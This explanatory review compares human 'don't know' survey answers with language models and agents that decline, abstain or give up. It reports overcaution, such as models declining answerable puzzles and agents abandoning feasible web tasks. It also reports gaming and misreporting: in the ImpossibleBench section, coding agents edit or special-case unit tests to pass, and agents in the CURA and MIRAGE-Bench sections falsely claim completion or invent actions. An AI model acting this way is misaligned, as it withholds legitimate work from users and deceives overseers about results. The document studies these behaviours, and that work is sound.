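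*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that small payments for right answers and for "don't know" shrank the gap between the parties. At least on partisan questions, people who answer without knowing may be a bigger problem than people who know the answer but say "don't know". Guessing may also be a problem on science quizzes. Pew Research Center told people to give their best guess on one such quiz, but it acknowledges an analysis by Tourangeau, Maitland and Yan suggesting that discouraging guesses might measure understanding better.

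### The exception on Mechanical Turk

The main exception comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment there, on Google Surveys, and in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), a large online academic survey. About 2,600 people each answered five questions after an introduction that encouraged either guessing or answering "don't know".

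When "don't know" was encouraged, all three groups averaged 2.8 or 2.9 right answers and about one "don't know" per person. The table below shows how these averages changed when guessing was encouraged instead. The first two columns come from the regressions in Brown and Pope's *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*. The third is the remainder, assuming everyone gave some response to all five questions, and the last assumes that a third of blind guesses are right.

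| Platform | Change in "don't know" | Change in right answers | Change in wrong answers | Gain in right answers expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| CCES | −0.14 | −0.06 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, declines fell by 0.33, and nearly all of them became right answers, which rose by 0.30. If the workers had been guessing blindly, right answers would have risen by only 0.11 and wrong ones by 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in right answers runs from about 0.14 to 0.46, entirely above 0.11.

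The correction for guessing turns this into an estimate of hidden knowledge. The share of the extra answers that were right, p, is 0.30/0.33, or 91%. With a one-in-three chance of guessing right, the share people knew is (0.91 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 86%. This estimate is very imprecise, ranging from 14% at the lower end of the interval to more than 100% at the upper end. A result above 100% would mean that encouraging guesses also improved some answers that people would have given anyway.

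The drop of 0.33 is also an estimate. With its uncertainty included, the excess over guessing (0.19) is still about two standard errors from zero, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

These percentages apply only to the declines that the introduction changed. Even when encouraged to guess, Mechanical Turk workers still said "don't know" to about 0.58 questions on average, and the experiment can't show whether they knew those answers. Sturgis and colleagues' method, which presses everyone who declined, would have covered these remaining declines too.

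Brown and Pope confirmed Luskin and Bullock's finding on the other two platforms, but these results are weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem. Encouraging guesses reduced "don't know" answers so little that it could not have revealed much hidden knowledge. On Google Surveys, right answers would have risen by only 0.12 even if people had known the answer to every question they stopped declining. The measured gain was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the data are also compatible with people having known all of those answers.

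The contrast between platforms is more informative. Mechanical Turk workers gained about 0.3 more right answers than the other two groups, but extra guessing alone would produce a difference of only about 0.07. The contrast with the CCES depends somewhat on how the sample is weighted to match the population. With weights, encouraging guesses reduced "don't know" answers by 0.36 in the CCES, slightly more than on Mechanical Turk, and raised right answers by 0.10, close to the 0.12 expected from guessing. This fits well with respondents really not knowing the answers, although the weighted estimate has an even larger margin of error.

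In the supplement's data from the three platforms, men got 0.70 more questions right on average than women of similar age, education and party, and said "don't know" 0.36 times less. Women's extra "don't know" responses would account for about half the gap in correct answers if they knew the answer each time, and about a sixth if they would only have guessed. So the "don't know" option may exaggerate the gap on these five questions, but it can't fully explain it.

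### Why would Mechanical Turk workers hide what they know?

Brown and Pope attribute the difference to how these workers earn money. Many tasks contain attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading carefully, and workers' income depends on avoiding errors. After many such tasks, workers who have an answer they think is probably right may choose "don't know" rather than risk being wrong, even on a survey that doesn't penalise mistakes. An introduction that encourages guessing removes this worry, so they give their answer.

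This would mean that workers said "don't know" to avoid errors rather than to save effort. Nearly all the extra answers they gave when encouraged to guess seem to have been right. People paid by the task do have a good reason to hurry, but encouraging them to guess doesn't make remembering any easier. Workers who had been declining to save effort could have guessed just as quickly, and most of their extra answers would then have been wrong. Alternatively, the encouraged workers may have looked some answers up, which would have raised their scores even if they hadn't known the answers.

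Brown and Pope inferred the role of error avoidance by comparing platforms rather than by manipulating it experimentally. People on Mechanical Turk differ from CCES respondents in many ways besides their experience of quality checks, and controlling for age, sex, education and party removes only some of those differences. A cleaner experiment would take workers from one platform and randomly vary whether mistakes could cost them money.

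The workers' responses when the introduction encouraged "don't know" fit the explanation less well than the other results do. A general fear of mistakes should have made them say it more often than other people, but they said it slightly less often (0.91 times, against 0.99 and 1.03). Perhaps they also knew more and so were unsure about fewer questions. Or perhaps attention checks had trained them to follow instructions closely out of habit, so that they declined when told that declining was fine and answered when told to guess, without weighing the risk of a mistake.

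Shen and colleagues also ran their quiz on Mechanical Turk, and offering a "don't know" option didn't reduce the number of right answers on facts unwelcome to the respondent's party, so workers there evidently don't withhold what they know on every kind of question. Brown and Pope's result may depend on an introduction that encourages guessing, or on questions where people are fairly sure of the answer but not certain.

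For language models, the Mechanical Turk workers may be a better comparison than the general public, because training also rewards models for following instructions and can penalise their mistakes. The comparison is less useful for judging whether models decline to save effort. These quizzes mostly ask people to recall a fact, which takes a moment, whereas the logic puzzle about Jack required several steps of reasoning. People who rarely say "don't know" when they remember the answer might still say it often when they would have to work the answer out.

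## Adding "Unknown" to a model's list of answers

Survey researchers can't easily ask the same person a question with and without a "don't know" option, because people remember their first answer, as one of Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents did. A language model in a new session has no record of the previous one, so a researcher can give it the same question in both formats and see which answers "don't know" replaces.

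Comparing a model's answers with and without an "Unknown" option works best if the model would otherwise have given the same answer both times, and it may not have. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four small open models on four sets of 100 questions each. They asked every question with four options, and again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. Over 1,600 pairs of answers, the models switched to "I don't know" 32 times and to a different ordinary answer 439 times. Inserting an option changes the letters of the options after it, which may be enough to change a small model's answer. Of the 149 correct answers lost when the option was added, only 11 became "I don't know". A drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of over-abstention unless researchers also count how often the model declines.

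### True/false puzzles and four-option questions

Ling and colleagues used this design with three commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They took 500 logic puzzles from each of two collections, FLD, which contains artificial puzzles with proofs of 1 to 20 steps, and FOLIO, which contains shorter puzzles in ordinary English. The correct answer was "True" for half the puzzles and "False" for the other half. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then in a separate run could also choose "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in FOLIO).

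With "Unknown" as an option, the models declined 34.5% of the puzzles, and the share they got right fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. The last column below shows the drop in right answers divided by the number of declines.

| Model and puzzle set | Right without the option | Right with it | Declined | Right answers lost per 100 declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 56 |
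| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 58 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 57 |

Conditional accuracy rose from 79% to about 91%, so the models tended to decline puzzles they were bad at. They also declined many puzzles they would have answered correctly.

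Ling and colleagues found that adding "Unknown" as a fifth choice to four-option questions had little effect. They used 500 questions from each of four tests, covering school science, general academic knowledge, medicine and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model declined to answer more than 7.4% of the questions on any test.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models declined fewer of the four-option questions. GPT-5.4-nano got 51% right on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, and declined 5.6% of it. It got 62% right on the FLD puzzles and declined 69% of them. If models declined mainly out of ignorance or caution about mistakes, GPT-5.4-nano should have declined at least as large a share of LogiQA. Answer layout doesn't explain the difference either, since presenting the true/false puzzles with lettered options changed decline rates by at most 6.3 percentage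 points.

The exact numbers may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used versions installed on a partner company's own computers, and they report that these perform very differently from the public ones.

### A way to decline, or a third answer?

In the original FLD and FOLIO collections, the right answer to some puzzles is "Unknown", meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement. Ling and colleagues left those puzzles out of their main comparison, so offering only "True" and "False" implied that the premises settled the matter. Adding "Unknown" removed that information. Reading exams that offer "true", "false" and "not given" are harder than true/false exams for the same reason. A candidate who wrongly ticks "not given" has misread the passage rather than declined to answer.

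A model that picks "Unknown" may likewise have made a mistake in logic. This would explain why the option made so little difference elsewhere. A question that asks which of four drugs treats a disease usually has no premises that could be insufficient, so "Unknown" can only mean that the model doesn't know. The instructions differed in the same way. For the FLD puzzles, the researchers changed "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined", while for four-option questions they kept the instruction and added the option to the list.

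Ling and colleagues argue that the meaning of "Unknown" hardly matters, because models declined about as often when other words replaced it. This was true of "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", and also of "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the decline rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described choosing "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

But the researchers still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", even when the answer options were "True", "False" and "Cerulean". A model that had concluded "undetermined" could only choose "Cerulean". The result shows that models can work out what a meaningless label stands for, but it is little evidence of whether just any extra option would lead them to decline. To test that, the researchers would need to add "Cerulean" while asking only whether the statement was "true or false".

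The same ambiguity affects the models' explanations for declining. Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had given up because a puzzle was too difficult or whether it was objectively unanswerable. In 94.6 to 100% of cases, the models answered that the puzzle was unanswerable, which the researchers interpret as the models' failure to recognise their own abilities. However, "Unknown" already meant that the puzzle had no determinate answer, so this explanation only restated the original answer.

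Models also cite problems with the question when the option is "I don't know", which describes the respondent's knowledge. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example from a model trained to abstain. Asked what the monitor on a vaccine vial indicates, the model chose "I Don't Know" and said the question lacked context. The answer key listed a correct answer, but the objection had some merit, since the options describe colours and the question doesn't ask about colours.

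The models in Ling and colleagues' study distinguished settled puzzles from unsettled ones fairly well. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the puzzles where it was right and 34.5% of those where it was wrong. But at these rates, on a test with equal numbers of true, false and unsettled puzzles, about 45% of the "Unknown" answers would be wrong.

When "unknown" is sometimes the right answer, a change in instructions or training can make a model choose it far too often. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks which of two people did something, and half of its questions don't contain enough information to say. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model got 86.9% of the answerable questions right with no special instructions, 48.8% with written safety principles in the prompt, and 5.4% after further training to reason about such principles. Its accuracy on the unanswerable questions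 rose from 25.7% to 92.4% and then 97.0%. After the training, the model seems to have answered "unknown" to nearly everything. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found a milder form of the same trade-off with prompts meant to reduce bias.

A better experiment on the logic puzzles would tell the model that the premises prove or disprove every statement, and then offer the option "I can't work it out". A model that chose this option would be declining to answer, and its choice couldn't be a mistaken claim about the premises.

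### How many of the declined puzzles could the models solve?

Ling and colleagues made the models choose between "True" and "False" on the puzzles they had declined, and estimated from this that the models knew the answers to about 32% of them. But the researchers did this in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier reasoning and its answer of "Unknown". They also told it that the puzzle could be solved by reasoning.

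The model therefore had a second attempt, a hint that an answer existed, and its own notes. Some of the extra right answers may have come from this additional work. That would fit the idea that declining saved the model work, since it could reach the answer with more effort, but it doesn't show that the model already had the answer when it declined.

The original runs without "Unknown" did use new sessions, so they allow another estimate. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models declined 34.5% of puzzles. If the models did equally well in both formats on the puzzles they still answered when "Unknown" was available, then the whole drop came from the puzzles they declined, and they had originally got about 57% of those right (19.8 divided by 34.5). After the correction for guessing, this would mean they knew the answers to about 15% of the declined puzzles, less than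 half of Ling and colleagues' figure.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumption. If the option raised or lowered the number of right answers among the puzzles the models did answer by just 2% of all puzzles, the known share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. But a separate measurement supports the same conclusion. Ling and colleagues used a classifier to judge which answer the models' written reasoning supported. In the original runs, when the reasoning on these puzzles supported either answer, it supported the right one 58.2% of the time.

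GPT-5.4-nano declined the most, turning down 69% of the FLD puzzles. When it later answered the ones it had declined, it got only 52.5% right even with the hints, which is no better than chance. It may have declined most of them because it didn't know the answer, or at least couldn't find the proof. Accuracy was higher in the other five combinations of model and puzzle set, reaching 83.4% in one.

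Even 15% is well above the rate in quizzes given to people, where about 3% of "don't know" responses hide knowledge. However, remembering a fact is a different task from constructing a proof.

### What the models wrote before they declined

A model that declines after working out the answer has saved almost no work. Ling and colleagues looked for such cases with their classifier, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. It judged that the model's reasoning had reached the right answer in 40.6% of the declines. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that saving work caused those declines. The researchers conclude that the models often find the answer and then override it at the last moment.

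The classifier also judged that the reasoning had reached the wrong answer in 37.4% of the declines. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the split between right and wrong answers from an even one. If the models had found the answer and then suppressed it, right answers should have clearly outnumbered wrong ones. The classifier also looks for the passage with the strongest evidence in either direction, so it could mistake a passing remark for a conclusion.

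Across all puzzles, adding "Unknown" barely affected the reasoning. The classifier failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of cases without the option and 37.0% with it. On the puzzles that the models declined, though, the failure rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4%. So the option seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the final answer on those puzzles.

One of the FLD puzzles shows how this can happen. The puzzles are deliberately nonsensical, and this one asks whether "Kendra is presidential", which follows if a certain greenbottle is "a thirstiness". When the choices were "True" and "False", GPT-5.4-nano combined four facts to show that the greenbottle was a thirstiness, then used a fifth to reach the right answer. When it could also choose "Unknown", it found no single fact stating that the greenbottle was a thirstiness, and stopped there. When it was made to choose an answer other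 than "Unknown", it found a different proof.

This looks much more like abandoning a search early than overriding a finished answer. Saved work could explain it, but one puzzle isn't enough evidence, and the model may simply have searched less successfully the second time. In the Jack puzzle, the model similarly stopped one step short. Both examples suggest that a model may search harder for a proof when the task guarantees that one exists.

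Ling and colleagues also looked inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for signs of a late override. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its earlier layers to see which word each layer favours. The last eight of 33 layers favoured "UNKNOWN" much more strongly when it was a permitted answer than when it wasn't, while the earlier layers showed no such rise.

But a model is unlikely to produce "UNKNOWN" unless the prompt permits it, so we should expect some rise. The researchers didn't check whether the middle layers contained the right answer, "PROVED" or "DISPROVED", so they can't show that something later overrode it. The last layer also favoured "UNKNOWN" almost as strongly on puzzles the model got wrong without the option as on those it declined. We would expect this if the model lacked the answers, but it might also happen if the model was merely unsure.

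### Repetition, difficulty and training

When Ling and colleagues repeated the declined puzzles three times, the models declined 66.1% of them every time, compared with the 8.2% expected if each decline had been an independent draw at the model's usual rate. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed the decline rate by at most 4.1 points, and making the models' word choices more random changed it by at most 7.4 points. This rules out chance as the main cause of the declines, but the models may still have declined because they couldn't solve the puzzles, since a puzzle that is too hard for a model on one attempt will also be too hard on the next.

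Long proofs don't account for all the declines, because the decline rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps. Declines on such short puzzles are hard to explain if models decline mainly to save work. They are easier to explain if "Unknown" is a tempting wrong answer, since a statement can look unsettled even when its proof is short.

Instruction tuning seems to contribute to this effect. In Olmo-3-7B, permitting the answer "UNKNOWN" raised that answer's score in the last layers by 13.9 units in a version with instruction tuning, 4.7 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version with reinforcement learning but no instruction tuning. A tuned model may simply be more sensitive to which answers the prompt permits, so a larger rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model wrongly declines more often.

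Ling and colleagues made a more direct comparison of whole models by giving the puzzles to Google's Gemma 4 models at four sizes, before and after instruction tuning. At the two smaller sizes, tuning made the models both more accurate and more likely to decline. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of mistaken declines. At the two larger sizes, tuning still improved accuracy but hardly affected the decline rate. The gap closed because larger tuned models declined less than smaller ones, while larger base models declined more. Training therefore affects how often models decline, but the effect depends on the model.

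### Medical questions with an option to abstain

Ling and colleagues found almost no declines on multiple-choice questions, but one family of models behaves very differently. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an abstention option to about 2,000 medical exam questions. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and four of OpenAI's GPT models. They told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked for their best effort, so the prompt did not encourage abstaining.

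Most of the open models from outside the Qwen family rarely chose "Unknown". On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B got 52.8% right without the option, and Google's MedGemma-4B got 52.6% right. With the option and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen declined 60.0% of the questions and MedGemma declined 0.6%. The two models scored almost the same without the option, so a difference in knowledge, at least by this measure, can't explain the gap. It also can't explain why Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which got only 37% right, declined just 1.4%.

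Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 27.2%, while its conditional accuracy rose to 68%. It lost about 43 right answers for every 100 questions it declined. Blind guessing would have got 20 of every 100 right, since each question had five options. If we assume, as before, that the option to decline didn't affect Qwen's answers to the questions it did answer, correcting for guessing gives a known share of about 28%.

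Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often Qwen declined. Its decline rate was 38.2% without the request for step-by-step reasoning, and 17.4% with both that request and four solved examples. The examples listed "Abstain" as an option, but it was never the answer. They didn't teach Qwen much medicine, since its score without the "Abstain" option was 51.9%, slightly lower than before. A trained habit of declining in response to cues in the prompt explains this better than ignorance does. Qwen could also have been declining to avoid errors, if the examples made it more willing to risk a wrong answer.

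Machcha and colleagues also removed the most important clue from each question to see whether models would abstain when they should. Qwen's decline rate rose from 60.0% to 71.1%, so adding the option had a far larger effect than removing the information. Human reviewers checked the Qwen family's answers to 49 of these altered questions. They thought abstaining was right on 38, but the models abstained on only 5 of those. Even in a family where one model declines more than half of answerable questions, the models don't reliably abstain when they should.

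The results for the GPT models are harder to interpret. Machcha and colleagues report that these models never abstained in any condition. Yet adding the option lowered GPT-4.1-nano's score on MedQA from 54.0% to 41.0% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. The option may have distracted the model into choosing wrong answers, as with the small models in *Second Guess*, or the researchers' software may have recorded abstentions as wrong answers.

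They also conclude that offering the option makes models more uncertain. They measure uncertainty by how many answers a set must include to contain the right one 90% of the time. Adding an option can raise this number automatically. For GPT-4.1-nano with the step-by-step prompt, it rose from exactly 5 to exactly 6, which means the set included every option both times.

### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

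Models could also overuse "None of the above", though choosing it isn't always a way to decline, because it is a claim that the other options are wrong. Without special training, models seem to underuse it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on academic questions. Scores stayed close to normal when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, but fell by 30 to 50% when it replaced the right option and so became the right answer.

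Training a model to use the option changed this. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "None of the above" was sometimes right. In the version that improved most on questions where it was right, accuracy on those questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. But when the option was listed and another answer was right, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. On questions without the option, accuracy stayed at about 63%.

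The training evidently hadn't erased what the model knew, because the loss appeared only when "None of the above" was on the list. Presumably the model was now choosing that option too often. A trained habit should produce this pattern in the two-format design. The result is also cleaner evidence than the logic puzzles provide, because the researchers changed the training themselves.

The wording of an extra option also matters more than Ling and colleagues' results suggest. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models medical questions with the right answer removed, leaving three wrong answers and an extra option. On real clinical cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the extra option more than 50% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing among the four options at random would have given 25%.

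*SATA-BENCH* (2025) found a small difference in the same direction. Models picked answers until they chose an option that meant stop, and they tended to pick too many when that option was "I don't know" instead of "None of the above".

In another test, Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know". They told the models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they were too unsure to decide. On average, the models chose "I don't know" only 5 to 9% of the time, although they gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time. Models seem more willing to say that none of the listed answers is right than to say that they don't know the answer.

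This could reconcile the two sets of results on wording. The instruction in Ling and colleagues' puzzles defined the third answer as "undetermined", so "I don't know" and "Cerulean" were both statements about the puzzle, whereas in Guo and colleagues' test "I don't know" was a statement about the model. If that is the important difference, the instructions that come with a decline option may matter more than its label.

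## Telling a model that it may decline or give up

Even when a prompt doesn't list possible answers, it can let a model decline by telling it to stop if it can't do what the user wants. Developers often give this permission to agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking and typing on a website. Some requests are impossible, and an agent that never stops may make up a result. But an agent with permission to stop may abandon tasks it could have finished.

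### A hint that some tasks are impossible

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this in *WebArena*. They built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to do on them. About 36 of the tasks were impossible. One was to find the shop's phone number, which wasn't on the site.

The prompt told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this hint, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrongly labelled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, and its overall success rate was 11.70%. Removing the hint raised its success rate to 14.41%, but lowered the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 77.78% to 44.44%. It recognised these by reasoning about why they couldn't be done.

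The table converts these percentages into numbers of tasks, and adds the older GPT-3.5. Both models reasoned step by step before each action.

| Model | Hint | Feasible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

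With the hint, GPT-4 correctly declined 12 more tasks but completed 34 fewer feasible ones. The hint did more harm than good, but the loss was much smaller than one might expect from the number of mistaken declines. GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, about 426 tasks, but lost only about 8 successes for every 100 of these mistakes. It would have failed most of those tasks anyway, since it completed only 13% of the feasible ones without the hint.

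If GPT-4 had chosen at random which tasks to abandon, it would have lost about 55 successes. It lost 34, which suggests that it tended to abandon tasks it was bad at. When it gave up by mistake, it often reported that the task couldn't be done on the website, when it had only failed to find a way to do it. The models in the logic experiment may have made a similar mistake by concluding that no proof existed because they couldn't find one.

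GPT-3.5 could do so few of the tasks that the hint didn't hurt its performance. Five computer science students, who worked from largely the same instructions, completed 77.3% of a sample of feasible tasks and recognised all the impossible ones. So the hint doesn't necessarily make people give up on most tasks, at least when they can do them.

Later in 2023, Akter, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. With the hint, Gemini Pro called 80.6% of all tasks impossible and GPT-3.5 Turbo called 47.7% impossible, though only 4.4% were.

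Even so, the hint raised Gemini Pro's overall success rate from 6.25% to 7.12%. Its success on feasible tasks fell from 4.83% to 3.52%, a loss of about 10 tasks, but it recognised about 17 more impossible tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score also rose, from 6.36% to 8.87%, with almost no change on feasible tasks. An overall score can therefore improve while an agent abandons four tasks out of five, so it's a poor way to judge whether to tell an agent it may stop.

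Agents also gave up early on later web tasks that involved images. One agent, told to order a six-pack of green chocolate bars, found the right product but stopped because it couldn't see the "add to cart" button, which was a short scroll down the page. Other agents searched for a product once and quit when it didn't appear. They may have quit to avoid more work, but an agent might also take a missing button to mean that the shop doesn't sell the item. College students sometimes gave up on these tasks too, assuming they were impossible, though typically after searching for five to ten minutes.

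### Newer agents and impossible tasks

Many newer agents make the opposite mistake and carry on with tasks that can't be done. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saved the state of various tasks at the point where an agent should have noticed a problem, then asked models for their next action. Some of these tasks were impossible, for instance because the user wanted to fill in a field that didn't exist.

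On the unreachable goals, GPT-4o took a hallucinated action 59.3% of the time, meaning one based on something made up, such as clicking a button that wasn't there. The rate was 45.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In many of the remaining actions, the agent kept looking without making anything up or reporting the problem, so not all of them were declines. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model an average score, with partial credit for these incomplete responses. If partial credit was worth half a point, the scores imply that GPT-4o reported the problem only about 8% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 13%. These figures are rough, since the model that graded the actions agreed with human graders only about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also picked moments when agents were likely to make mistakes, so the results don't show how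 often the same models would abandon a task they could do.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, 2026) gave agents explicit permission to stop. They took tasks that several strong models had completed with software tools, and made 1,036 of them impossible by removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply "STOP" if the necessary tools were missing.

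The models wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, followed by its open model GPT-OSS-120B at 24.3%. The other seven models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, averaged 57%.

The two OpenAI models also had the lowest success rates on the original tasks, at about 51%, compared with an average of 58% for the others. They may have stopped on tasks they could have done, or they may just have been worse at the tasks. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how often models stopped mistakenly, which would distinguish between these explanations.

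The smallest Qwen model continued on 73.9% of the impossible tasks and completed 57.9% of the original ones, while the largest continued on 44.7% and completed 59.0%. This suggests that a more capable model can get better at stopping on impossible tasks without completing fewer of the original ones.

### A command that calls for human help

Coding agents given an impossible task may also fake success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks and changed their unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, so that they contradicted the written instructions. The researchers told agents to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

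On one set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to write the function and not modify the tests. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain the problem if they found a faulty test, reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Scores on the original, solvable problems showed no statistically significant difference between the two prompts. But the stricter prompt also told the models not to tailor their code to the tests, so permission to stop may not explain the whole drop in cheating.

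The same kind of prompt worked less well on larger tasks that involved several files. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of one set of these tasks, and o3 on 49%. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a command that flagged the task for human intervention and ended it at once. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The agents already had written permission to stop, so the command seems to have made a large difference. Respondents in the online opinion survey likewise chose a listed "don't know" far more often than they skipped a question. Agents without the command also had more chances to cheat, because they had to keep going for a fixed number of turns and were told about each failed test. This is unlikely to explain a drop of 45 points, since allowing repeated attempts raised cheating by only about five percentage points on average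 across the models.

Zhong and colleagues describe the command's harm to performance on solvable tasks as "relatively small". The hint in WebArena harmed GPT-4's performance much more, perhaps because GPT-4 could do so few of the tasks. The coding agents also had a narrower permission. They were to flag a task only if they found a specific error in it, whereas the WebArena agents only had to believe that a task was impossible.

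An agent's designers can also make the decision to stop a separate step. The computer-use agent in *CURA* (2026) checks whether each task is feasible. This check rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the 333 feasible ones, so the true rate of mistaken rejections on similar tasks is probably below 1%.

The agent falsely claimed to have finished all seven impossible tasks that got through. These tasks also cost 2.8 times as much to run as an average task. If the check hadn't reached a decision within its limit of 20 turns, it let the task through, which happened 14 times. This default avoids rejecting feasible tasks, but may let some impossible ones through.

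### From neutral wording to threats

Researchers have also varied how strongly a prompt encourages a model to decline a question. For *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with four ordinary answers and a fifth option, "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, making the fifth option correct.

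The prompt had three versions. The neutral one listed the fifth option without encouraging the model to choose it. The cautious one warned that wrong answers could have "extreme negative impacts", and told the model to choose the fifth option if it had "the slightest suspicion" that it didn't know the answer or that the answer was missing. The threatening one repeated the warning, added that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for the model's mistakes, and told the model to answer only if it was "super super confident".

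The table gives results for three of the six models on 1,000 exam questions, without step-by-step reasoning. Half of the questions were answerable, so a model's decline rate on those is twice its overall decline rate, minus its decline rate on the unanswerable ones.

| Model and prompt | Answerable questions: right | Answerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
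| GPT-4 Turbo, neutral | 77.0% | 2.4% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, cautious | 75.0% | 3.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threatening | 76.0% | 4.6% | 55.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, neutral | 59.4% | 4.4% | 86.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, cautious | 53.8% | 16.8% | 53.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, threatening | 58.6% | 8.8% | 76.2% |
| Mistral 7B, neutral | 46.6% | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Mistral 7B, cautious | 26.6% | 57.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral 7B, threatening | 45.2% | 22.2% | 70.0% |

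With the threats, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly answered far fewer of the unanswerable questions and lost only about one right answer for every 100 answerable ones. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, lost far more with the cautious prompt. For every 100 answerable questions, it declined 48 more and gave 20 fewer right answers. That is about 42 right answers lost per 100 extra declines. Blind guessing among four options would have got only 25 of those 100 right, so Mistral could evidently have answered some of the declined questions without guessing.

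The threatening prompt produced fewer declines than the cautious one in all of the six models except GPT-4 Turbo. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the threatening prompt, which was longer, was too complicated for weaker models to follow. The cautious prompt may also have lowered the threshold for declining, since almost any question can raise a slight suspicion. In either case, the wording of the instruction seems to have affected these models more than the severity of the threatened consequences did, which fits a trained habit better than a careful effort to avoid errors.

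The fifth option makes these results harder to interpret because it combines "I don't know" with "None of the above", which is a claim about the other answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues defend combining them by arguing that the model avoids answering either way. But Guo and colleagues found that models choose "None of the above" more readily than "I don't know", so some of these apparent declines may be wrong answers.

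Permission to decline led to a larger loss of right answers when the subject was unfamiliar. On questions about the scales of Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, GPT-4 Turbo declined 7.8% of the answerable questions with the neutral prompt and 30.8% with the threatening one. Its right answers fell from 48.0% to 38.4%, again a loss of about 42 right answers for every 100 extra declines. The share of unanswerable questions it wrongly answered also fell, from 67.2% to 37.8%.

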